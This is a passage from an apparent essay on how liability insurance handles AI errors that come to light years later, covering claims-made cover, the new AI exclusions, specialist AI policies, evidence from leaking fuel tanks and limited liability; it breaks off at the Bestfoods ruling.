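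A firm that closes, sells itself or switches insurers can buy an extended reporting period, also called tail cover. The insurer accepts claims that arrive after the policy ends, but only for errors made before a cut-off date, usually the day it ends. The claims-made version of the standard general liability form automatically includes 60 days of tail cover, or five years for incidents that the firm reports within those 60 days. The firm can also buy an unlimited period for no more than twice the annual premium. E&O and D&O insurers more often sell a fixed number of years.

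Many policies also let a firm give notice of circumstances. Suppose a developer discovers in December that its model has been miscalculating drug doses, and tells its insurer what went wrong and who may have been hurt. If a patient sues three years later, the insurer treats the claim as if it had arrived in December, so it falls under the policy in force that December even if the next year's policy excludes AI. But the developer can't give notice of an error it hasn't found.

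Insurers usually treat claims from the same or related errors as one claim, made in the year of the first. This could matter a lot for AI because one flaw can affect many customers. Halbreich points out that a new claim may fall under an old policy whose limit earlier claims have used up, or in a year when the firm never gave notice. Grouping claims can also help the policyholder if the old policy dates from before insurers began to restrict AI cover.

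### An error that falls between two policies

Suppose a developer sells an AI tool that checks a retailer's invoices. An update on January 1, 2027 makes the tool miss duplicate bills. The retailer overpays by about $333,000 a month for 18 months, until it notices the error on June 30, 2028. By then it has lost $6 million, and it sues the developer that September.

The developer has had E&O insurance since January 1, 2025. A larger company buys the developer on October 1, 2027, nine months into the problem. As is customary, the developer buys tail cover, in this case for six years, and the new owner arranges a policy for conduct after the sale. The tail policy excludes any claim that involves conduct after the sale, and the new policy excludes any claim that involves conduct before it. The retailer's claim involves conduct in both periods, so both insurers refuse to pay. Halbreich calls this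 a "straddle" claim and says that even experienced deal lawyers can miss the gap.

The result depends partly on how the retailer words its complaint. If the retailer blames only the faulty update, all the alleged conduct took place before the sale and the tail insurer should pay. If the retailer also alleges that the developer failed to monitor the tool in 2028, which may well be true, the claim spans both policies.

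A merger is only one way to lose the cover. The table assumes that the limit is above $6 million and ignores deductibles.

| What happened to the developer's insurance | Most the insurers would pay |
|---|---|
| It renewed every year and kept the 2025 retroactive date | $6m |
| It changed insurers on January 1, 2028, and the new one reset the retroactive date to that day | $2m |
| It renewed on January 1, 2028, but with an AI exclusion | $0 |
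| It let the policy lapse on January 1, 2028, without tail cover | $0 |
| A buyer acquired it on October 1, 2027, and both policies exclude straddle claims | $0 |

In the second case, the new insurer could pay for at most the last six months. It would pay nothing if it persuaded a court that the only error was the January 2027 update.

The example also has a short latency period. If the retailer had noticed the overpayments in 2034, the tail cover would already have run out, even without a straddle. To stay covered until then, a developer that remained independent would have to renew its policy every year with the same retroactive date and no new exclusion.

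### The three standard AI exclusions

Insurance policies that do not mention AI can still cover losses from it, which is known as "silent" cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering about 20 years ago. Insurers later excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI.

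Most US general liability insurers base their policies on forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements, or additions that change a policy's terms. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", describes them.

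| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some invasions of privacy. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods a firm has sold or work it has finished. CG 35 08 therefore applies to the kind of policy a manufacturer would rely on if an AI error in a product hurt someone years after the sale.

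All three endorsements define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses." They give text, images, audio, video and code as non-exhaustive examples. A chatbot that drafts discharge summaries clearly fits this definition. A sepsis model that produces a risk score probably doesn't, because generative AI is usually distinguished from AI that makes predictions or decisions, though an insurer could argue that a score is a "response." Most of the well-documented latent errors come from predictive models, so the standard endorsements may not exclude claims arising from them.

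The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. When this phrase appears in the part of a policy that grants cover, US courts usually require only some causal connection. They disagree about whether the same broad test applies in an exclusion. Suppose a manufacturer uses a chatbot to write the manual for a heater, and the manual leaves out a warning that would have prevented a fire. The fire arises out of generative AI on almost any reading. Now suppose the manual is accurate and a faulty valve starts the fire, but the owner's lawyer argues that a better manual would have told people to inspect the valve. The insurer could then argue that the exclusion bars the whole claim, although the manufacturer would have faced much the same lawsuit if a person had written the manual.

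### How many insurers use them

There is good evidence that insurers want these exclusions, but less evidence that they have added them to customers' policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests they received from subsidiaries of large insurers.

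Approval lets an insurer exclude AI for some customers and not for others. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin, who expects insurers to adopt the endorsements soon but says nobody will know how widely until renewals come in. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo, made the most confident forecast, telling Big "I" that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo has a commercial interest in that prediction because it sells a replacement for the lost cover.

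Insurers have reasons for caution. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable. Insurers can't tell how often losses will happen or how large they could get, and they can't see which models a customer runs or how it controls them. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that approves an entire run of defective products before anyone notices, so what might have been one claim becomes thousands of identical ones.

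### Broader exclusions in other policies

Some insurers have written exclusions that go much further. Berkley, for example, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O and E&O policies. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, the exclusion applies to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. That definition includes both the sepsis model and the chatbot, but it may not include the student lender's original scorecard, whose weights people picked by hand. Big "I" reports that the exclusion also applies to AI use by "any person or entity." A firm could therefore lose cover because of a tool its supplier used.

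AI exclusions in D&O, employment practices and E&O policies probably matter more for latent errors than ISO's general liability exclusions do, because general liability insurance rarely covered a lost job or loan. Claims over biased hiring usually fall under employment practices insurance, and those over faulty software under technology E&O. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that several insurers have put absolute AI exclusions into D&O and employment practices policies, and that some E&O insurers refuse to cover AI outputs. Since these policies are usually claims-made, a firm that accepts such an exclusion at its 2027 renewal also loses cover for biased decisions from 2024 that nobody has yet discovered.

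Insurers can also reduce cover without an explicit AI exclusion, by narrowing the definition of a covered service or relying on an answer in the application form. Fenwick also describes "classification risk," where the same AI error leads to different results depending on how the claimant frames it. For example, a retailer whose hiring software rejects older applicants might face a discrimination claim, which its employment policy excludes because AI was involved. If the retailer then claims on its cyber policy, where AI cover has so far been most stable, the insurer can reply that nobody broke into its systems. Jones Day and Fenwick both advise policyholders, so their warnings may lean toward the worst case. Jones Day also notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly, which should help firms whose use of AI was incidental.

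### The AI policies on sale

A few specialist insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. Testudo's policy, sold through the Lloyd's of London market, covers financial loss, bodily injury and property damage from AI outputs, along with defamation, copyright claims and the accidental release of protected data. The policy is meant for businesses that use other companies' generative AI, for example in a customer service chatbot. When it announced the policy, Testudo would not yet insure the developers of generative AI or firms that customize foundation models. It told Big "I" that developers already had cover under technology E&O, a type of policy in which some insurers are now restricting cover for AI.

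Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products or insure a single AI tool. According to CSIS, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sell AI insurance.

CSIS puts the highest limits on these products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That might be enough for a retailer with a faulty chatbot. But if a dosing tool injured 5,000 patients and each claimed $50,000, the claims would total $250 million, and the insurance would pay at most a fifth of that.

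The length of cover is as much of a problem as the limit. Testudo's policy is claims-made. If a deployer buys a one-year claims-made policy in 2027 with a retroactive date of January 1, 2027, it has no cover for errors made in 2025. It has cover for claims that arrive in 2035 only if it keeps renewing until then, and a young specialist insurer may have left the market or changed its terms. The new AI policies can replace some of the cover that general liability insurers are withdrawing for this year's claims, but they don't replace an occurrence policy, which still covers injuries discovered decades later.

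A large firm can also set up a captive, an insurance company it owns. Fenwick suggests using one to fill gaps between policies. A captive can put money aside for late claims, but unless it buys reinsurance, the firm still pays for its own losses.

### What Anthropic told investors

The largest developers face losses far above the limits these policies offer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage." Anthropic adds in the filing that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO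 Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. The filing's information about past losses is firmer evidence. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case brought by authors. OpenAI seemed to be in a similar position a year earlier. Semafor reported in October 2025 that the company might have up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's settlement, though accounts of the figure differed.

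Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of others with no upper limit. A deployer whose own insurer excludes AI may be able to recover some losses from Anthropic this way. But technology companies often limit indemnities to particular claims, such as copyright, so they may not cover a patient's injury or a biased loan decision. More commonly, according to CSIS, AI vendors cap their liability and leave deployers to pay the rest. A deployer whose insurance excludes AI and whose vendor has capped its liability would pay most of a large late claim itself.

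### Which pollution disputes are likely to recur

The AI endorsements are unlikely to revive the dispute over "sudden." The 1970s clause used that word, which has two meanings, to separate the pollution it covered from the pollution it excluded. The AI endorsements make no exception for sudden or accidental errors, so an error that arises out of generative AI is excluded however long it lasted.

In this respect the AI wording is closer to the 1986 pollution exclusion, which replaced one dispute with another. Almost any substance can be a pollutant in the wrong place, so courts had to decide how far the exclusion went. In *American States v. Koloms* (1997), a faulty furnace filled a building with carbon monoxide and made people ill. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the exclusion applied only to traditional environmental pollution, so the insurer had to provide cover. But in *Deni Associates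 v. State Farm* (1998), Florida's Supreme Court found the wording clear and enforced the exclusion after ammonia spilled from a blueprint machine in an office building.

Courts will probably split in the same way over AI. Generative AI now helps write much of the world's software, so a court following the Florida approach could find that AI played some part in many ordinary accidents. A court following the Illinois approach might limit the exclusion to harm that the AI's own output caused. Insurers could avoid some of these disputes by excluding only specified uses, and policyholders can ask for an exception for incidental use, as Jones Day recommends.

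The New Jersey argument about misleading regulators looks weaker against the AI exclusions, because Verisk has said openly that the endorsements let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure," as quoted by Big "I". An insurer could still face that argument if its own filing described the exclusion to a state regulator in milder terms. The filings may also help policyholders with claims under older policies. If an insurer denies that its 2024 policy covered AI, the policyholder can ask why it later needed an exclusion.

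A retroactive law like Superfund is possible but not expected. The EU's new product liability rules do not apply to older products, and Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act. But judges also change liability law through their rulings, which normally apply to past conduct. An insurer that still sells occurrence cover for AI therefore bears some of the risk that worried insurers in 1985.

Firms and insurers will continue to dispute which year's policy pays for injuries in years when firms had occurrence policies without an AI exclusion. Under claims-made policies, they will argue about the retroactive date, whether two claims are related, and what the firm knew when it renewed.

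An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and AI can make this harder than it usually was with pollution. A laboratory can usually identify a solvent in groundwater, but a finished manual, drawing or piece of code may carry no trace of the tool that produced it. If a roof collapses in 2040 and nobody kept a record of how the designer calculated the snow load in 2027, the insurer may be unable to show that generative AI was involved, and would then have to pay any loss the policy otherwise covers. If the designer had kept the chatbot's answers, the insurer could use them to refuse the claim.

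## Whether insurers make firms safer when claims arrive late

Insurance can make a firm less careful because someone else pays for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. But insurers want to avoid paying claims, and they can use the price and terms of a policy to push the firm toward more care. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can sometimes do this better than government because they are better at collecting the information that safety rules depend on.

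Insurers have sometimes promoted safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. After US law made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers probably didn't cause all of that decline, since factory work was changing for other reasons too.

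An insurer can influence a policyholder in several ways. A deductible leaves the firm with part of each loss. The insurer can charge riskier firms more, judging the risk by visible features, such as the age of a machine, or by the firm's record of claims (experience rating). It can also audit the firm, and it can refuse cover or payment unless the firm follows certain safety practices. For example, according to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect power plants, and their findings affect the premium.

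Skeptics, among them Abraham and the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, doubt that this amounts to regulation. In Trout's summary, they see these tools as a Band-Aid for a problem that insurance itself created. Suppose a firm would spend $1 million a year on safety without insurance, $400,000 with insurance, and $900,000 once its insurer starts auditing it. The audits helped, but the firm still spends less on safety than it would have without insurance.

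Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. They compare it with cyber insurance. After some hacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That made the company harder to sue but kept it from learning how to prevent the next attack. Trout accepts this criticism but adds that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they generally require certain protections, such as a second login step.

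### Paying early for late harm

An advantage of insurance, especially for late claims, is that the firm pays the premium up front. An insurer that expects to pay a claim in 2035 will charge for it in 2027.

In the earlier example with a mean latency of 8 years, a firm without insurance expected to pay for 45% of the harm it caused. An insurer that discounts at 3% and is certain to survive would expect to pay for 64%, and a premium that reflected those payments would cost the firm that much. At a mean latency of 25 years, such a premium would raise the firm's share from 19% to 29%.

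Insurance helps only if the premium falls when the firm takes care. A fully insured firm that pays the same premium either way saves nothing by being careful. At the 8-year latency, if the insurer passes on less than 71% of what a precaution saves it, the firm has less reason to take the precaution than it would without insurance.

In the hospital testing example, the insurer would have to pass on almost 95% of its savings as a discount for a fully insured firm to run the test. The test costs $3 million and prevents $5 million of harm, of which the insurer would save 64%, or about $3.2 million. Under strict liability, the uninsured firm skipped the test because it expected to save only $2.3 million.

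Even a cruder premium, based only on a company's size, its industry and how widely it uses AI, rises when the company deploys more AI, as Trout points out. It therefore discourages risky expansion, though it doesn't reward testing.

### Why the insurer's tools weaken over a long tail

Trout thinks insurers could greatly improve on what firms would do about long-tail risks by themselves, but struggle to do so. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so it benefits if people believe insurance makes AI safer, although it did not fund the research. Trout's doubts about long tails are more persuasive because they run against the company's interest.

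A deductible does nothing if the policyholder has closed by the time of the claim. If each firm had a 5% chance of closing each year, about a third would be closed after eight years.

Experience rating has the same delay. Suppose an error leads to a claim eight years later, and the insurer then raises the premium. With the 8% discount rate and the 5% chance of disappearing, the firm gives that increase about 35% of the weight it would give an immediate one. The managers in the earlier example, who stay five years on average, give it 7%.

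The insurer may also not know whose premium to raise. If a dosing tool has harmed patients for years, the fault could lie with the developer's update, the hospital's settings or a data supplier that no longer exists. Even when the insurer knows which firm is responsible, it may not know which of that firm's practices to object to.

Insurers can audit firms and set conditions of cover before any claim arrives, but they need to know what to check, and they normally learn that from past claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that AI changes too fast for insurers to learn this way, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish on their own has been doubling about every four months. Insurers may learn mostly about 2027 models from a claim that arrives in 2035.

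An insurer that works out what to check may not benefit much. Trout notes that after an insurer has helped a customer reduce its risk, a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium. If the avoided claims would have arrived many years later, the competitor has plenty of time to make that offer.

Finally, underwriters may gain from setting premiums too low, because cheap policies sell well now and the claims arrive years later, when the underwriter may have left the job. Trout reports this as a suggestion from other scholars and gives no estimate of how common it is. Where it happens, policyholders get cheap cover for risky activities, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

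### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Some of the best evidence that insurance can reduce slow, hidden harm comes from gas stations. Steel fuel tanks corrode underground over many years, and a leak can reach drinking water before anyone notices. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring tank owners to show they could pay for a cleanup. They could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per leak or join a state fund.

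Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund for tank owners, who typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or 40 years old. A fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent, and Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and its tank owners needed private insurance from July 1, 1995.

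Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used this difference as a natural experiment in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*. They compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records on about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
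| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

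That estimate assumes that without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. Michigan started with a higher rate and older tanks, so it may have had more room to improve anyway. If its rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

Private premiums varied a lot with the tank's age. In 2004 the insurer Zurich charged about $300 a year for a new single-walled tank and $1,850 for one more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, which was more than the roughly $2,700 it cost to bring the expense forward. An owner in Illinois who did the same saved nothing on the fund's fee.

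About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which removed more of their old tanks. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. The two states lost about the same share of their stations, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier.

The study covers only one state that switched, Michigan. Yin and colleagues can't rule out that owners there reported fewer of their leaks after 1995, though they think it unlikely because the penalties were high. Nine other states later closed their funds to new claims, and the researchers wanted someone to repeat the analysis there.

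A more basic limit is that Michigan's tank owners had coverage both before and after the switch. The result therefore shows that a risk-based premium works better than a flat fee, but not that insured firms take more care than uninsured ones.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines fail because small stations can escape them through bankruptcy, and that safety mandates fail because regulators can't monitor every station. Checking that a station has insurance is much easier than checking its maintenance. According to the R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*, their study found that leaks fell to about 65% of the number expected without the switch. But the study relies on the same policy change in Michigan, so it is not independent confirmation.

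### What insurers could see at a gas station

A hidden fuel leak is not hard to find if someone looks. An owner can compare fuel deliveries with sales, install a sensor or test the soil. Federal rules have required some form of leak detection on every tank since 1993. Regulators also require an inspection when an owner removes a tank, and buyers normally test a site before buying it. An owner who fails to report a suspected leak faces a penalty of $11,000 a day. Because of these rules and tests, a leak that might have stayed hidden for decades leads to a claim within a few years.

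Engineers also knew which tanks were likely to leak. In one California study that Yin and colleagues cite, more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Insurers could therefore charge for the risk before any leak occurred. Experience rating mattered much less. Zurich added 10% to 20% to the premium after a leak, while the oldest single-walled tanks cost about six times as much to insure as new ones. The tank market worked mainly because insurers didn't depend on experience rating, the tool that a long tail weakens most.

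Policy conditions probably helped too. Tennessee warns tank owners that most policies pay only if the tank fully complied with the rules. The state funds had similar conditions, but an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators did not always enforce them. Owners and state legislators had come to see the money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay could leave a polluted site without cleanup.

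Some AI errors are as easy to test for as a leaking tank. An insurer could ask a lender to run its model on past applications each year and compare the results by race, or ask a hospital to count how many sepsis cases its model missed. Trout and colleagues suggest using scores from such tests to help set premiums while claims data is scarce.

Insurers lack a good estimate of how much each AI test or safeguard reduces claims. Decades of experience with steel made such estimates possible for tanks, but a developer may replace an AI model several times a year. The US also has no general equivalent for AI of the rules that require tank owners to look for leaks and report them. Testing an AI design tool on sample buildings may also fail to reveal an error in a particular drawing, such as understating the weight of snow on a roof.

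### Occurrence and claims-made cover as incentives

How much an insurer cares about a latent error depends on the type of policy it sold. Suppose a dosing tool injures a patient at the start of 2027, and such injuries take an average of 8 years to come to light. An insurer that sold an occurrence policy for 2027 must cover the whole injury, up to the policy limit. One that sold a one-year claims-made policy has only about a 12% chance of paying, because most such injuries stay hidden past the end of the year. If the average is 25 years, the chance is 4%.

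The occurrence insurer therefore has much more reason to insist on testing before the hospital uses the tool. A claims-made insurer that expects to keep the customer for five years has more reason to do so than one that expects to keep it for less time, since 46% of the harm would come to light in those five years. But it can raise the premium or stop insuring the hospital once the first claims arrive, so it may prefer to wait for claims instead of insisting on testing.

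Claims-made cover gives insurers faster feedback than occurrence cover and lets them ask about new problems at every renewal. An occurrence insurer may sell underpriced policies for a decade before it learns of its mistake. Frequent renewals also put some pressure on the policyholder, because a firm that expects to need insurance in 2032 has a reason to avoid errors in 2027 that could make its cover more expensive.

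The drawback of this feedback is that a developer whose insurer refuses to renew can lose cover for errors nobody has discovered yet. A developer with plenty of money then has to pay the claims itself, and that prospect gives it a good reason to be careful in 2027. A small developer may be unable to pay, and its owners may not worry much about losing cover for old errors if they plan to close the company anyway.

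Federal rules for fuel tanks soften this problem slightly. They require a claims-made insurer to accept claims for six months after its policy ends, unless a new policy keeps the old retroactive date or an earlier one. Six months might be long enough to test the soil around a tank, but it is very short for an AI error that takes years to surface.

### What an AI exclusion does to care

Excluding a risk from an insurance policy removes both the cover and the moral hazard that comes with it. The effect on the firm's safety depends on how well the insurer was pricing the risk and how much money the firm has.

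In this example, the flaw discussed earlier, which has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 million of harm, costs $200,000 to fix. The table shows how much a firm expects to save by fixing it. The insured firms have cover for the full $50 million.

| Firm's position | Saving if claims arrive at once | Saving at a mean latency of 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Insured, same premium with or without the fix | $0 | $0 |
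| Insured, premium fully reflects the fix | $500,000 | $318,000 |
| AI excluded, firm has more than $50 million | $500,000 | $225,000 |
| AI excluded, firm has $5 million | $50,000 | $23,000 |

If the insurer charged everyone the same premium, an exclusion makes the wealthy firm more careful because it now bears the whole loss. It fixes the flaw even at the longer latency, though doing so is barely worthwhile. The firm with $5 million can't lose more than that, so it leaves the flaw alone. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the general point that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care about causing even more harm.

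The exclusion reduces care the most when a small firm loses coverage from an insurer that was pricing the risk well. The firm would have fixed the flaw if its premium reflected the fix, because it would have saved $318,000. Under the exclusion, the fix would save it only $23,000, so it leaves the flaw in place.

Some firms will respond by using less AI. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, partly because customers often refuse to work with uninsured suppliers. Using less AI would prevent some latent errors, but firms might also give up tools that make fewer mistakes than the workers they would have assisted.

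CSIS also objects to the exclusions, which it calls "regulating by withdrawal." In its view, insurers that leave take their inspections, conditions of cover and shared safety standards with them. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of local building rules. Trout and colleagues similarly note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. A firm that has to manage its own AI risk may test its own tools, but it has little reason to write standards for other firms.

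This is a good argument for AI policies with serious conditions attached, and a few such policies exist. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, now ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI before offering cover. The argument is weaker as a defense of the silent cover that most exclusions remove. Insurers mostly never priced AI under those policies, and CSIS itself stresses how little they can see of their customers' AI, so they probably weren't making those customers much safer. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

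The exclusions do take away insurers' chance to improve. Fire insurers learned what to inspect by paying fire claims. An insurer that pays no AI claims can't learn this way, so if it decides to sell AI cover in 2035, it will have little idea which of the precautions firms took in 2027 were worth a discount.

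## Firms that cannot pay when the claim arrives

A court can award any amount of damages, but the claimant can collect only what the firm and its insurers have. Shareholders normally don't have to pay the rest, because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested. Hansmann and Kraakman observe in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that this rule encourages excessive risk-taking because corporations can avoid the full costs of their activities.

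A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Suppose an uninsured start-up with $8 million sells an AI tool that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The tool has a flaw that costs $300,000 to fix and has a 1 in 50 chance of causing $40 million of harm, so the expected harm is $800,000. But the start-up can't lose more than its $8 million, so its own expected loss is $160,000. That is less than the cost of the fix, so it doesn't fix the flaw.

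The start-up has even less reason to limit the size of the harm. Suppose regular checks would catch the error early and cut the damage from $40 million to $10 million. That would reduce expected harm by $600,000 but save the start-up nothing, because a $10 million claim would still take everything it has. A small firm may therefore gain nothing from early detection, which is one of the main protections against latent errors.

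Some economists have argued that a judgment-proof firm might still take enough care, or even too much. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that if a claim bankrupts a firm, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. If the chance of bankruptcy is 30%, a dollar of care costs the owners only 70 cents. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) replies that sensible owners would pay themselves any spare cash as dividends rather than leave it in the firm for claimants to take, so each dollar spent on care costs them a full dollar. This reply applies to firms financed entirely by shareholders.

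### What owners can do before the claim arrives

A long delay gives owners time to move money out of the firm. If the start-up's owners pay themselves $6 million before anyone discovers the flaw, the firm has only $2 million left to lose, and its expected loss falls from $160,000 to $40,000. The owners could also sell the business, split it up or close it.

The law mostly limits this for only a few years. US courts can recover money a firm paid to its owners if the payment left it unable to cover its debts or was meant to cheat creditors. Claimants usually have to challenge the payment within about four years. With a mean latency of 8 years, 61% of the harm is still hidden after four years, and with a mean latency of 25 years, 85% is. In Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, people can normally sue a company for three years after it dissolves.

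Old occurrence policies can outlast the firm that bought them. In 2013 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed asbestos claims to proceed against Krafft-Murphy, a company that had dissolved in 1999, because it still had unused insurance. A firm with only claims-made cover leaves no insurance for later claims once that cover ends.

*Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation* (Mason and Swanson, 1996) models owners who plan their exit in advance. The owners invest in a firm that may owe large damages about 20 years later. After about ten years, they choose how much to spend on care, how much to pay themselves and how much of the firm to sell. For some firms, the most profitable plan is to spend nothing on care, sell everything at that point and keep the money. Mason and Swanson call this "looting," a term they take from work on the US savings and loan crisis.

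Whether looting pays depends largely on what the owners lose by closing. Suppose a firm is worth $10 million if it stays open, but faces a 20% chance of a claim that would take everything. Staying open is then worth $8 million to the owners, so they do better by closing if they can sell the assets for $9 million, but not if the assets would fetch only $6 million. In one version of Mason and Swanson's model, looting is more profitable than responsible behavior once owners can recover more than about 86% of what their capital is worth.

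They contrast oil companies, whose rigs and tankers earn high returns as long as the firm stays in business, with the toxic waste dumps of the 1970s, whose operators needed little more than a leased field. Clay or plastic linings delayed the leaks but did not prevent them, so operators had more time to leave. The United States ended up with an estimated 10,000 abandoned waste sites and more than $100 billion in cleanup costs. An AI start-up that rents its computing power resembles the dump operator more than the oil company, unless it has built a brand that would lose its value if the firm closed.

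The legal scholar Mark Roe thought such planned closures would be rare because the managers who run modern corporations would not want to shut them down. Mason and Swanson leave this out of their model by assuming that managers act only for the shareholders. Roe's objection is weaker for a start-up whose founders own much of it. But owners can plan around a liability only if they suspect it, and many AI errors are hidden from the developer too. A start-up is more likely to close because it ran out of money than to escape a liability, and this leaves the victims just as badly off.

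### Small firms in hazardous industries

A large company can also hand the dangerous part of its business to someone else and keep the rest. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that long delays and large damages give companies a strong reason to do this. US liability for workplace disease expanded in the early 1970s, so they ran a regression on the entry of small firms into US industries between 1967 and 1980. They measured an industry's danger by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. More small firms entered the more dangerous industries, and van 't Veld and colleagues describe the association as strong.

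Van 't Veld and colleagues show that small firms could gain ground even if no large firm split itself up. A small firm can escape large claims through bankruptcy, so it can charge less than a rival that expects to pay them. The entry of small firms therefore doesn't prove that large ones were shedding dangerous work. Van 't Veld and colleagues think their account adds to Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation rather than replacing it, since a later study of the same data found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries were doing fewer stages of production themselves.

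*Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows that higher liability can lead new firms to enter even when every firm can pay for the harm it causes. If higher liability makes harm costs rise steeply with a firm's output, each firm produces less, which leaves room in the market for others. New firms then indicate that liability is working. Evasion and efficient restructuring can therefore produce the same pattern, and Ringleb and Wiggins's regression can't fully separate them.

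Individual cases show that companies do sometimes move risky work to firms that can't pay. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, describe how Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to a small company owned by two former Allied employees. The company bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished pesticide back. After its plant contaminated the area, regulators fined the company $3.8 million, but it was worth only $32. A court also fined Allied more than $13 million for its own pollution.

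Alberini and Austin also studied chemical spills across US states from 1987 to 1995. They found evidence consistent with firms in states with strict liability for polluters moving riskier processes to smaller companies, and thought the practice was widespread.

Shipping companies made similar changes around the time of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to figures that van 't Veld and colleagues cite. Some of that increase may have come before the law.

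### What happened after the Bestfoods ruling

The best evidence that limited liability affects care comes from the Superfund law on hazardous waste. In June 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company does not owe cleanup costs merely because it controls a subsidiary that polluted. The parent pays only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

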